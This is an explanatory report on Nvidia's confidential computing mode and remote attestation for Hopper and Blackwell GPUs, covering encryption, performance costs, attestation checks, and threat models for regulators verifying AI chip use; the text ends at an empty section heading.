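The encryption method, AES-GCM, also attaches a tag to each message. If the company changes one bit of a scan in the buffer, the tag no longer matches and the GPU rejects the message. Both ends also count the messages and include the count in the encryption, so the GPU rejects old messages that are sent again. If the company records message 12 and resends it after message 40, the GPU decrypts it using its own count, 41, and the tag doesn't match.

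AES-GCM can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data with one key. In the first general release for the H100, a customer who reached the limit had to restart the virtual machine, according to Nvidia's release notes. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the software now replaces the key automatically, but Nvidia's August 2025 release did not yet support this on the B200.

### Inside the GPU's memory

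While the GPU's compute units work in the protected region of memory, the hardware blocks them from the rest, so a faulty program can't accidentally write sensitive data, such as a patient's scan, to unprotected memory. The copy engines can move data out of the protected region, but they encrypt it on the way.

Sources disagree on whether data in the protected region of GPU memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that Blackwell keeps data encrypted in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues write that data must be in plaintext there for a GPU to process it. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not test the protection, so their statement relies on Nvidia's documents.

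Those documents support Gu and colleagues' account. In the white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the GPU moving data into secured memory, decrypting it and then processing it. They list encrypted links between GPUs as a Blackwell feature but never say that Blackwell encrypts its memory. A mention of keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories" suggests the opposite, but it may refer to the session keys, which protect data on its way into and out of GPU memory. Both generations very probably hold the data in memory unencrypted and rely on blocking access to it. The memory chips are in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open or probe the package to read them, and Nvidia doesn't claim that its GPUs resist such an attack.

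The GPU's memory has to be erased after use because the next customer may get the same GPU. When the driver frees a block of memory, it sends signed commands to SEC2, a security processor on the GPU, which checks the signature and then overwrites the block with zeros. At a reset, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the rest of the server can access it. Changing the confidential computing mode also requires a reset, so the cloud provider can't turn it off partway through a job and read the customer's data.

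### Why the CPU matters

The hospital's virtual machine holds the scans before they reach the GPU, and its driver holds the session keys. If the company could read that machine's memory, it could get both without attacking the GPU.

The mode therefore depends on a CPU with its own memory protection, either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The original SEV hides the memory's contents but still lets the hypervisor tamper with them in some ways, such as by replacing a page of memory with an older copy. A later version, SEV-SNP, protects against this. The white paper gives SEV as the minimum and recommends SEV-SNP, but elsewhere treats SEV-SNP as necessary. A customer with secrets to protect should insist on SEV-SNP.

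The GPU doesn't enforce the requirement for a confidential virtual machine. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Does AMD SEV or SEV-ES support H100 CC?*, the H100's mode could work even in an ordinary virtual machine. The GPU would still encrypt its traffic, but the hypervisor could read the keys from the driver's memory. A hospital or regulator therefore needs evidence about the CPU as well as the GPU.

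### The register firewall

Software controls a GPU and reads its state through the chip's registers. The operator's software can normally reach these registers through a 16-megabyte range of addresses and read the GPU's memory through another range. Confidential computing mode blocks access to the protected memory and most of the registers.

Gu and colleagues tested the register block on an H100 with a program that read the whole 16-megabyte range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. They ran the program first with confidential computing mode off and then with it on.

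| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With confidential computing mode on, the number of locations with a readable value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. The operator also can't tell a blocked register from an address with no register, because both return zero.

The remaining 1,042 are harder to judge. Nvidia leaves some registers open so that operators can manage the card, but it hasn't published what most of them do. Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain them. Their program only read the locations, so the scan doesn't show which ones an operator could change.

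Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the mode also limits the server's maintenance computer to anonymous information about the card's health, and that the GPU disables JTAG, a connection engineers use to debug chips.

### What the operator can still see

The mode encrypts the contents of messages between the driver and the GPU, but leaves some information about them exposed. Gu and colleagues recorded this traffic on an H100 with two older driver versions and found that the operator could see when the driver sent commands and how far the GPU had got with them. The operator could also sometimes guess the type of command from its length. Transfer times hinted at transfer sizes, since transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

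An operator could change some of the exposed data as well as read it. Altering the markers that show which command comes next might make the GPU skip or repeat a command. The operator still couldn't write a new command, because that requires a session key.

None of this exposed the customer's data itself. But the researchers couldn't follow the path a customer's own programs take, because Nvidia's software for that path is closed-source. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the surrounding data too.

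### Hopper and Blackwell compared

| Feature | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU per virtual machine | Yes | Yes |
| Several GPUs per virtual machine | All eight in a server | Up to eight |
| CPU–GPU traffic | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Direct encrypted transfer over PCIe | No | Designed in, but not in use by mid-2026 |
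| Data in GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind access controls | Very probably the same |

The protected mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs is called Protected PCIe, after the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. Nvidia declared it generally available with CUDA 12.8. It encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the CPU but, for speed, leaves the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted. All eight GPUs belong to one virtual machine, so the lack of encryption matters mainly if someone can physically tap the links. A cloud company, or a state that owned the server, could in principle do that.

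Blackwell closes this gap with dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The software came later than the chips, as it had with Hopper. A B200 owner who asked why NVLink didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs was told that support would come in a later release. By 2026, Nvidia listed the feature as supported on both the B200 and the B300, which is part of the faster Blackwell Ultra line.

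Direct transfer would eliminate the bounce buffer. The CPU would let the GPU access the virtual machine's private memory, and hardware at both ends would encrypt the PCIe link. This needs support from the GPU, the CPU and any switch between them. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of Nvidia's driver still used only the buffer on both Hopper and Blackwell, and Asad and Grunseid found no direct transfer in the newer version they tested.

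In both generations, the mode protects at most eight GPUs in one virtual machine. A larger job needs multiple virtual machines, and Asad and Grunseid report that the mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, which is the usual way to speed up transfers between servers. The data has to pass through both servers' CPUs and their bounce buffers instead. They didn't measure the slowdown, but it could be large for a training run on thousands of GPUs. Vera Rubin may change this, since VentureBeat reports that its racks encrypt every connection between components.

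### Chips for the Chinese market

Like the H20, the older H800, a version of the H100 for China with slower links between GPUs, supports the mode. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list both parts for use with one GPU per virtual machine, and a reply in the forum thread *Does H800 support HCC?* confirms the H800's support. Nvidia names three Blackwell parts as supporting the mode, the B200, the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000, and none of them is a special version for China.

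A smuggled H100 also has the mode, which doesn't depend on the chip's location, though the operator would still need a suitable Intel or AMD CPU. So if China agreed to verification based on confidential computing, many of the Hopper chips already there could be included.

### What the mode costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid made the most detailed measurements on Blackwell. They ran each job with and without confidential computing on one server with two Intel CPUs and eight B200s, keeping the disks, models and GPUs the same. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the measured slowdown is small, but they also report the bad results.

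In the table, the slowdown for running a model is the loss in tokens (short pieces of text) per second, and the slowdown for training is the extra time per step.

| Job | GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Running Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 | Under 1% in most tests of varying load |
| Running MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
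| The same | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Running MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14.4% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| The same, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% |

The paper's headline figure for the slowdown when running a model is 1–3%. That is fair for a well-configured server generating long answers, but a company that installed standard software in mid-2026 could lose more than a third of its speed. The modified software also slowed by more than 3% in some tests, including 6.5% for one combination of input and output lengths. The headline range for training, 10–13%, leaves out the 24% result.

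The GPU's calculations themselves hardly slow down. Most of the cost on a single GPU comes from giving it work, because each command has to pass through an encrypted channel. Submitting one took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of 12.25. One common program for running language models submits about 185 commands for each round of tokens, so the expected delay is:

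185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28. The remedy is to record the whole sequence of commands once and submit it as a single unit. In a synthetic test with confidential computing mode on, this cut the time per round from 6,358 to 2,589 microseconds, compared with 2,500 microseconds with the mode off.

The 34–39% loss has a related cause. The software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential computing mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Moving the copying to a separate thread mostly solves this.

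When a job uses several GPUs, encrypting the links between them adds overhead that better software can't remove. Direct copies over NVLink ran 11–18% slower, and the delay for a small message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The effect on performance depends on how the job is divided. When Asad and Grunseid split each layer across GPUs, which required constant communication, the performance loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as inputs got longer. With a different model and a division that required less communication, it fell from 11% to 2%. Training slows down more because it requires a lot of communication between GPUs.

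Loading a model is much slower with confidential computing mode on. The link from CPU to GPU carried 51.6 gigabytes per second with the mode off and between 3.5 and 10 with it on, depending on the test. A 100-gigabyte model that would otherwise load in about two seconds could take 10 to 29 seconds, which hardly matters if the model then runs for weeks.

Nvidia measured similar losses in its own test on B300s. The 14 results in its table show losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%. In the headline above the table, Nvidia claims up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the results are 98% or higher.

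Gu and colleagues cite six older projects, from 2024 and 2025, that measured the mode's performance on Hopper or tried to improve it. Hopper and Blackwell use the same bounce buffers and encrypted command channel, so the causes of the slowdown are the same. The percentages from those projects don't apply to Blackwell, though, because the chips and the software have changed.

### What an inspector would see

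If a treaty limited the training of large models, an inspector might visit a data center in which every GPU runs in confidential computing mode. The inspector could copy the servers' memory, record the PCIe traffic and read the GPUs' registers, but would get only encrypted data and zeros. The mode blocks both the inspector and the cloud company's technicians because they are outside the virtual machine. To learn about the job, the inspector would need the cooperation of whoever controls the virtual machine, or an agreed program inside it that inspects the model privately.

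The mode also removes a possible source of indirect evidence about how a GPU is being used. GPUs have performance counters, circuits that count events such as memory reads to help programmers find out why their software is slow. Training a model and answering questions with it make different demands on a GPU, and an inspector might be able to use the counts to tell them apart. But an operator could use the same counts to learn about a hospital's work, so Nvidia disables all the counters when the mode is fully on.

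The CC-DevTools development setting keeps the encryption and leaves the counters available. A treaty could require this setting, but that would weaken secrecy for every customer. The inspector would also need some assurance that the counts are genuine, because they would pass through software that the inspected company controls.

An outside observer can still measure a GPU's power consumption, but the mode can change that consumption. In Asad and Grunseid's test of Qwen3-8B under heavy load, the GPU drew 687 watts with the mode off and 543 watts with it on, because it spent more time waiting. An inspector who had learned to recognize jobs by their power use with the mode off could misjudge the same jobs with it on.

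These protections apply only if the operator has turned the mode on. A cloud company does so because its customers ask for it, and a state might do so because a treaty required it. A smuggler in Shenzhen has no such reason, since a diverted H100 trains a model at full speed with the mode off and needs no special CPU.

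## Remote attestation: how a GPU's report is checked

A hospital that rents an H100 should have a verifier check the GPU's attestation report before it sends any scans. The hospital can run the verifier itself or use one that Nvidia runs, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).

### The protocol

Gu and colleagues followed the exchange on an H100, and Nvidia lists the result of each check. Together they give these steps:

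1. The verifier generates a random 256-bit number.
2. It asks the driver for a report, and the driver passes the request and the number to the GPU.
3. The GPU puts the number and its measurements in a report and signs it with its attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the GPU's certificates and their revocation status, then the report's signature and the random number.
5. It reads the driver and firmware versions in the report and downloads the reference integrity manifest (RIM) for each. A RIM is Nvidia's signed file of the measurements expected for one version.
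6. It checks the signatures and certificates of both RIMs.
7. It compares the measurements in the report with those in the RIMs.
8. It returns a verdict, which NRAS signs if it did the checking.

The process for a single Blackwell GPU is identical, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

The certificate check and the comparison catch different kinds of fraud. Suppose a cloud company without an H100 writes a program that imitates one. The program can copy every expected hash from Nvidia's manifests and pass the comparison, but it fails the certificate check because Nvidia has never certified its key. If the company has a genuine H100 but changes a setting that the GPU measures, the certificates are valid and the comparison fails.

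### What the report contains

The report has 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card). Each record contains a hash, the measurement's size and a code for the type of measurement.

The term "driver" measurement is misleading, because the GPU doesn't measure the driver program itself, which runs on the CPU. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported loading a modified version of Nvidia's kernel driver and finding that the check still passed. The reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it.

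Outsiders also can't tell what most of the records describe. *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page from the internet standards body IETF, examines the manifest for one of Nvidia's network cards. The manifest has five measurements, identified only by number, and Nvidia hasn't documented what the first one means on that card. The GPU manifests use similarly uninformative labels, so a verifier can find out that record 23 has changed without learning which component it covers.

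### A match and a mismatch

Suppose that the hospital's verifier has downloaded the two RIMs and reaches these records. The numbers are invented, and real hashes are much longer.

| Record | Hash in the report | Hash in the RIM | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3fa9 | 3fa9 | Match |
| 23 | b071 | 62ce | Mismatch |

Record 5 shows that the GPU has exactly the component or setting Nvidia expects there. Record 23 differs from its expected value, so the whole report fails, even if every other record matches. The verifier can't determine what changed, because a hash doesn't reveal the data behind it.

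A GPU may fail attestation because its operator tampered with it, but there are harmless causes too. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by setting fuses that permanently turn off faulty memory channels. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements have changed. In an advisory about drivers 550.0 to 550.90.12, Nvidia warns that repaired GPUs can fail attestation and writes that such failures "are not a security vulnerability". A regulator that treated every failure as evidence of cheating would wrongly accuse some owners of repaired GPUs.

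A verifier can accept harmless variations if the RIM lists more than one allowed value for a record, and Gu and colleagues describe a comparison with "allowed values". To investigate an unexplained failure, an investigator would want at least the numbers of the mismatched records. The first version of Nvidia's results format for NRAS included them, along with the reported and expected hashes. The third version gives only success or failure for the comparison as a whole. A regulator should therefore keep the original report so that it can repeat the comparison itself.

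### Where the expected values come from

Nvidia generates the reference values when it builds each driver and VBIOS, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its RIM service. The service is essentially a public file store, and the verifier uses the versions in the GPU's report to find the right files. For example, the IETF page lists a file called NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, where GH100 is the Hopper chip and 535.104.05 is the driver version.

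The driver RIM and the VBIOS RIM each cover some of the records. The verifier checks that they don't both give an active value for the same record, since the correct value would then be ambiguous. Each RIM has its own certificate chain, separate from the GPU's. As with the GPU's chain, the verifier supplies its own copy of the root certificate, so an operator can't substitute a RIM of their own.

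RIM certificates expire much sooner than GPU certificates. In a sample verdict that Intel (2026) published for two Blackwell GPUs, the GPU certificates are valid until the end of the year 9999, but the certificates for the two RIMs expire in October and December 2027. A GPU whose firmware never changed could pass in 2026 and fail in 2028, unless Nvidia had issued a new certificate for the old RIM. A treaty that relied on these checks for decades would need a commitment from Nvidia to keep renewing the RIM certificates.

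A match also doesn't mean that the firmware is up to date. The IETF page shows that Nvidia still offered the manifest for driver 535.104.05 in April 2025, though newer drivers had replaced it. A GPU with that driver's firmware could match its manifest and still have every flaw Nvidia had since fixed. Nvidia can revoke a RIM's certificate, but a careful verifier would also set its own minimum driver and VBIOS versions, which it can enforce because the verdict includes both.

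### Local checking and NRAS

| Task | Local checking | NRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the GPU's report | Software on the server | Software on the server |
| Check signatures | The local verifier | Nvidia |
| Supply revocation status | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Supply the RIMs | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Compare the measurements | The local verifier | Nvidia |
| Issue the verdict | The local verifier | Nvidia, with a signature |

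Local checking still needs two of Nvidia's servers, one for RIMs and one for certificate status. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes this as a balance between local control and cloud support. Nvidia also offers Trust Outpost, a program that stores copies of both kinds of data nearby, which could help a data center with no direct internet connection. A stored RIM remains usable until the GPU's firmware changes, but stored certificate status replies soon go out of date, so the data center would have to import new ones regularly.

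Nvidia recommends the remote option in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Nvidia also says that NRAS runs in a secure, attested enclave, which should make it harder for an intruder to tamper with the checks. For a hospital without security specialists, NRAS may well be the safer choice. It is a worse choice for a government that doesn't trust Nvidia, because the government can't see how NRAS produced its result. Nvidia publishes the code for local checking, so the government's engineers could read it and write their own version.

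A cloud company that runs the local verifier on its own GPUs could edit the program to print "success" every time, then send that result to a regulator. The regulator should instead send the company a random number as a challenge and check the signed report on the regulator's own computer. Nvidia's software lets the company collect the report without checking it. The company could also forward a verdict from NRAS. The verdict contains the random number, so the company couldn't reuse an old one, and changing the verdict would invalidate Nvidia's signature.

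Intel runs a service that sends GPU reports to NRAS and returns no verdict if NRAS doesn't respond. A long delay can also cause the random number to expire, so the customer has to start again. If customers don't send a key that identifies their Nvidia account, Nvidia doesn't guarantee a level of service and may limit the number of requests. Intel's local verifier avoids the call to NRAS.

### What it means to trust Nvidia

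Nvidia makes the GPU and certifies its key. It also signs the firmware, publishes the expected firmware hashes and, if the customer uses NRAS, decides whether the report passes. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, the standard description of remote attestation, treats these as separate roles that different organizations could fill.

| Nvidia's role | What a dishonest or coerced Nvidia could do | What a wary verifier could do |
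|---|---|---|
| Maker | Keep a copy of a GPU's key and imitate the GPU | Inspect the hardware in person |
| Signer of firmware | Sign firmware with a hidden function | Demand a review of the source code |
| Author of expected values | Publish that firmware's hashes as genuine | Accept only hashes from reviewed versions |
| Judge | Return a false verdict | Check the report locally |

Verifying the report locally removes only the last of these dangers. If Nvidia signed firmware with a hidden function and published its hashes, a local verifier that worked correctly would still accept the GPU.

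A verifier with its own list of approved hashes would be better protected. It could save the manifests for one firmware version, have experts review that version, and reject each later version until they had reviewed it too. This would delay security updates. For a proper review, the experts would also need Nvidia's source code and need to know how the hashes are produced from it. The developer who asked about driver measurements wanted to know whether anyone could reproduce them without a GPU, and the reply didn't explain how.

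Nvidia could also give one verifier a special manifest and everyone else the normal one. Verifiers could detect this by comparing the files they received, which is easy because the RIM service returns a SHA-256 hash with each file.

The hospital can reasonably accept all this, since Nvidia would lose a lot of business if customers caught it helping a cloud company read their data. China would have much more reason to worry about a treaty check that relied on an American company subject to American law. A US order could make Nvidia pass American GPUs that should fail, or revoke the certificates of Chinese GPUs that should pass. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has done either, but an agreement between rivals shouldn't depend on Nvidia never doing so.

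### The terms of use

Under its current terms, last modified on 4 September, Nvidia (2026) requires a paid licence for commercial use of its attestation software and services. Developing a product with them is free, but a company must buy a licence before it offers that product. Nvidia guarantees a level of service only to customers with a commercial licence.

Some of the conditions protect the final customer. A cloud company that stores Nvidia's results must publish how often it does so, report revocations promptly, and not alter any results it presents as Nvidia's. It also can't stop its customers from using Nvidia's services directly, so the hospital can contact NRAS itself instead of relying on the cloud company's check.

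Nvidia may collect the customer's IP address and data that identifies each GPU. The terms mention a "device unique identity key pair", which probably means the public key and its certificate, since a key pair includes the private key and Nvidia claims that the private key never leaves the GPU. Licensed companies have to keep records of their use during the subscription and for at least three years afterward, and Nvidia can audit them, normally at most once a year.

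Nvidia does not appear to have written these conditions with regulators in mind. The free licence covers only product development, so an agency that checked thousands of GPUs every week would presumably need a paid licence or a separate agreement. It is less clear whether the agency would have to pay to use the local software. Nvidia releases most of that software's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but the terms also count the software as part of the product that requires payment. An agency with its own verifier would still need Nvidia's services for manifests and revocation status. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows a request that includes a key from the user's Nvidia account, so the company could cut off an individual user.

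### What the CPU's report adds

Suppose the cloud company supplies the software for the hospital's confidential virtual machine and has modified the Nvidia driver in it. The modified driver agrees on session keys with the GPU as usual, then writes them to memory that the company can read, which lets the company decrypt every scan. The GPU's report still passes, because the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered.

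The GPU's report can't reveal this attack, because the GPU doesn't measure the driver. The CPU produces its own attestation report, with measurements of the software in the virtual machine and a signature that leads back to Intel or AMD. If the hospital knows which measurements to expect, it can detect the modified driver.

| Item | In the GPU's report | In the CPU's report |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS and fuses | Yes | No |
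| Firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU | Yes | Presumably, as part of the virtual machine's image |
| The driver itself | No | Yes, if the measurements extend to it |
| The customer's application | No | Yes, if the measurements extend to it |
| Programs that the GPU runs later | No | No |

The measurements don't automatically cover every file on the virtual machine's disk. The developer in the forum thread suggested two Linux features that could cover the rest. IMA can record a file's hash before the system uses the file, and dm-verity checks data read from a disk against a hash fixed in advance. If the CPU's report covers that fixed hash, replacing the driver on the disk would either cause a read error or require changing the hash, and the hospital would notice the changed hash.

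Intel's service combines the two reports:

1. A program in the virtual machine collects one report from the CPU and one from each GPU, up to eight GPUs per request.
2. Intel checks the CPU's report and sends the GPU reports to NRAS.
3. NRAS returns a signed verdict.
4. Intel checks the signature on that verdict and includes the results in its own signed verdict.

The combined result gives the hospital one document to check, but the hospital now has to trust two chip companies. Intel warns that a GPU report alone "doesn't provide a complete confidential computing solution".

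A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report could in principle come from different servers. A shared random number proves that both are new, but a dishonest operator could pass the number to a GPU elsewhere. The software in the virtual machine has to prevent this. If the CPU's report shows that the driver is genuine, the hospital can rely on the driver to request the report from the same GPU it shares session keys with.

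Neither report lists the programs that the GPU will run, because the customer loads them after the reports are made. The CPU's report can help identify them indirectly if the virtual machine contains one fixed application and can't load anything else. But a typical AI developer often downloads new code and data, so two virtual machines with identical reports could do different work. Proving what happened in a training run requires other methods.

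### Outside confidential computing mode

Most of the GPUs that interest an export regulator probably run with confidential-computing mode off. Blackwell GPUs can still attest with it off, using Nvidia's Corelib software library. Nvidia's *Introduction* to Corelib describes how the library collects signed reports and certificates directly from the GPU's firmware. The operator needs administrator rights on the server to use Corelib, according to Nvidia's *Getting Started* guide.

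Hopper can't currently do this with any tool that Nvidia supports. Corelib supports only Blackwell, and Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data-center GPUs, offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia's *DEB Installation* instructions specify that this attestation is for systems with the mode off and that Hopper GPUs can use the rest of the service without it.

The restriction on signing outside confidential computing mode is very probably in software. In *Signing a message using private key on GPU without restricting/interrupting workloads*, mark-cooper asked whether the hardware could sign a message without entering this mode, and the reply was "It can in principle." The question didn't name a GPU model, but Hopper already has the fused key and the circuits to sign reports. Only Nvidia could make the change, because the GPU runs only Nvidia's firmware.

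Until then, a regulator could ask the owner of an H100 to turn the mode on, produce a report and turn it off again. Each change requires a reset, which would interrupt any work on the GPU, so the owner of a cluster in the middle of a training run would object to doing this often.

Corelib runs on servers with Arm processors such as Grace, so a regulator could probably check the identity and firmware of the Blackwell GPUs in GB200 NVL72 racks, even though these racks can't use confidential computing.

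A report is also less useful with the mode off. It describes the GPU only at the time of signing, so an operator could answer a challenge, then reset the GPU minutes later and load an older signed version of the firmware. People outside the data center might not find out until the next check. If the mode were on, the reset would delete the session keys and end the hospital's job, so the hospital would notice. A regulator could make this harder by sending challenges at unpredictable times.

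Blackwell can sign reports with confidential computing mode on or off, so a passing report doesn't by itself show that the hospital's scans are protected. Nvidia's list of results has entries for secure boot and debugging but none for this mode, though one of the 64 records may reflect it. The hospital can also have its driver confirm the mode, if the CPU's report has shown that the driver is genuine.

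### After a failed check

A failed check doesn't stop the GPU. In confidential computing mode, the GPU can't run the customer's work until its state is changed to Ready with a command from inside the virtual machine. According to Nvidia's documentation for its attestation software, the GPU "is not automatically marked Ready after attestation". The customer, or management software acting for the customer, decides whether to give the command.

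The GPU doesn't seem to require a successful attestation before a customer marks it as Ready. The command to do so doesn't include the attestation result, so a customer could apparently send it after a failed check or without any check. Nvidia's overview of its attestation services calls attestation the "gatekeeper" for confidential computing, which seems accurate only when the customer follows the recommended procedure. With confidential computing mode off, the GPU doesn't need the command.

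If the verifier can't find a RIM for the reported version, the cause may be a driver or VBIOS that confidential computing doesn't support. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to look for a supported version and, if the problem continues, to stop using the failing version and report it to Nvidia and the machine's owner. The GPU can't enforce this advice.

A failed check affects the operator when someone else holds something the operator needs, such as the decryption key for an AI company's model. Nvidia describes a separate program that releases such secrets only after a successful check. If the check fails, the GPU still works, but the cloud company has only an encrypted copy of the model. The hospital can likewise refuse to send its scans if the check fails.

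A smuggler who trains his own model on his own data doesn't need a key from anyone, so he can ignore a failed check or never request one.

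## The threat model: whom the features protect, and against whom

A threat model is a list of the attackers and attacks that a product should withstand. Nvidia wrote its threat model for confidential computing mode with cloud customers in mind, such as a hospital that rents an H100 for its scans. A regulator who relies on the same features has to worry about different attackers, and Nvidia does not promise protection against some of the attacks they could use.

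### Nvidia's two lists

Nertney and Mandakolathur list five kinds of attack that the mode should resist. The table applies each to the hospital.

| In scope | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | The cloud company's hypervisor tries to read the scans | The CPU and GPU block access to protected memory |
| Basic physical attacks | A technician records the traffic on the PCIe connection | Encryption |
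| Software rollback | The company installs old firmware with a known flaw | Limits on old versions, and the attestation report |
| Cryptographic attacks | Someone tries to work out a session key from the traffic | 256-bit keys and a value that changes with every message |
| Data rollback and replay | The company resends an old message | A message counter |

They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, which means making a system unavailable without reading or altering its data.

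Nvidia's stated goal for basic physical attacks is to prevent devices listening on PCIe or the server's main memory from obtaining data or code. PCIe listening devices are common because engineers use them to debug new chips. One example of a sophisticated attack, according to Gu and colleagues, is opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside.

Some attacks are harder to classify, such as tapping the unencrypted NVLink traffic in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, NVLink is proprietary, so the equipment to tap it may be hard to obtain. That would stop most technicians, but a state could probably build the equipment itself.

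### Why the exclusions suit a cloud service

Nothing inside a GPU can stop the cloud company from unplugging the server. Nvidia's exclusion covers only cases like this, where the operator cuts the virtual machine's network connection or the GPU's power. Nvidia does try to stop a malicious customer from crashing the server or leaving the GPU unusable for the next customer. If the company cuts the power, the hospital loses time, but its scans stay secret because the session keys disappear. The hospital also notices immediately and can move to another provider.

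Sophisticated physical attacks are a poor way for a cloud company to read a customer's data. According to Gu and colleagues, opening a modern GPU's tightly layered package is likely to destroy the chip. The company would risk an expensive GPU and its reputation for one customer's data. It would also have to succeed before the job ended, when the session keys expire. Stronger physical protection would probably make every GPU more expensive, and few cloud customers would want to pay for it.

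According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), users of today's trusted execution environments have to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody with physical access will attack the machine. A hospital, for example, has a contract and the law to support that trust.

### When the operator is the suspect

A regulator wants true statements about a chip, and the operator may want to falsify them. The operator may also be the chip's user or be working with the user. Confidential computing mode protects a user from an operator, so it wasn't designed for either case.

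This changes even the software attacks on Nvidia's first list. Gu and colleagues note that published attacks on Nvidia GPUs typically assume the attacker has direct access to the GPU. A cloud company would have to break into the hospital's virtual machine to get that access, but a smuggler has it from the start. But many of these attacks steal another user's data, which doesn't help a smuggler working alone. Secure boot also still stops him from loading his own firmware.

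*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for circuits that stop unlicensed chips, assumes an attacker running a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. Its more ambitious threat model is a state that attacks its chips openly, may have helped design or manufacture them, and may know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides the possible attackers into three groups and sets a standard of protection for each.

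| Attacker | Likely methods | Standard of protection |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding fees or reports | Mostly software flaws and disguised workloads | Cheating costs more than complying |
| A well-funded group outside government | Physical attacks on selected chips, with commercially available tools | Cheating costs more than complying |
| A state | Work in a specialist laboratory, or a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture | Cheating leaves evidence |

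A smuggler who resells H100s could belong in either of the first two rows, depending on his resources and his buyer.

### The exclusions from a regulator's point of view

Suppose the regulator sends a challenge to a GPU in Malaysia and gets no reply. The operator may have disconnected the data center from the internet while its GPUs kept training over their internal network. A cloud provider loses money during an outage, but an operator trying to avoid reporting benefits from one.

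A better attestation report wouldn't help, because the operator can withhold any report. The regulator should therefore enforce its reply deadline even during network outages. Firmware that stopped the GPU unless someone renewed its licence would also discourage the operator from withholding reports.

The case for excluding sophisticated physical attacks also weakens. A GPU's fused key lasts as long as the chip, so an attacker with physical possession can spend years trying to extract it. A state laboratory could destroy 20 GPUs while learning how to extract a key and still gain from succeeding with the next one.

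A report by the research organization RAND, quoted by Ansari, states that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well the H100 would resist determined attackers and that new chips could be necessary. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers it essential to protect chips strongly against tampering, potentially even by states. There seems to be no public estimate of what it would cost to extract an H100's fused key, so a regulator can't yet say which of these attackers the chip would stop.

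### The October 2025 finding

In October 2025, academics showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the CPU protections that GPU attestation relies on, SecurityWeek reported. *TEE.fail*, Georgia Tech's short summary of the research, mentions training proprietary AI models as one use of these protections.

The CPU makers replied on 28 October. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the finding didn't change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

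The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He has a point, since confidential computing is sold mainly as protection from the company that runs the machine, and that company has physical access to it. But both makers had stated the limit before the finding, and a careful customer could have taken it into account.

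Vendors may still release fixes for attacks outside their stated scope, but customers can't count on it. In December 2025, AMD released updates against a different physical attack that it also considered out of scope, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

Nvidia's lists date from August 2025, and the company doesn't appear to have changed them since the finding. Its goal of protecting main memory from listening devices now looks too broad, because the CPU, not the GPU, protects that memory, and AMD and Intel don't promise to resist such attacks. So a customer should rely only on the CPU maker's narrower promise.

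### What the finding does and doesn't affect

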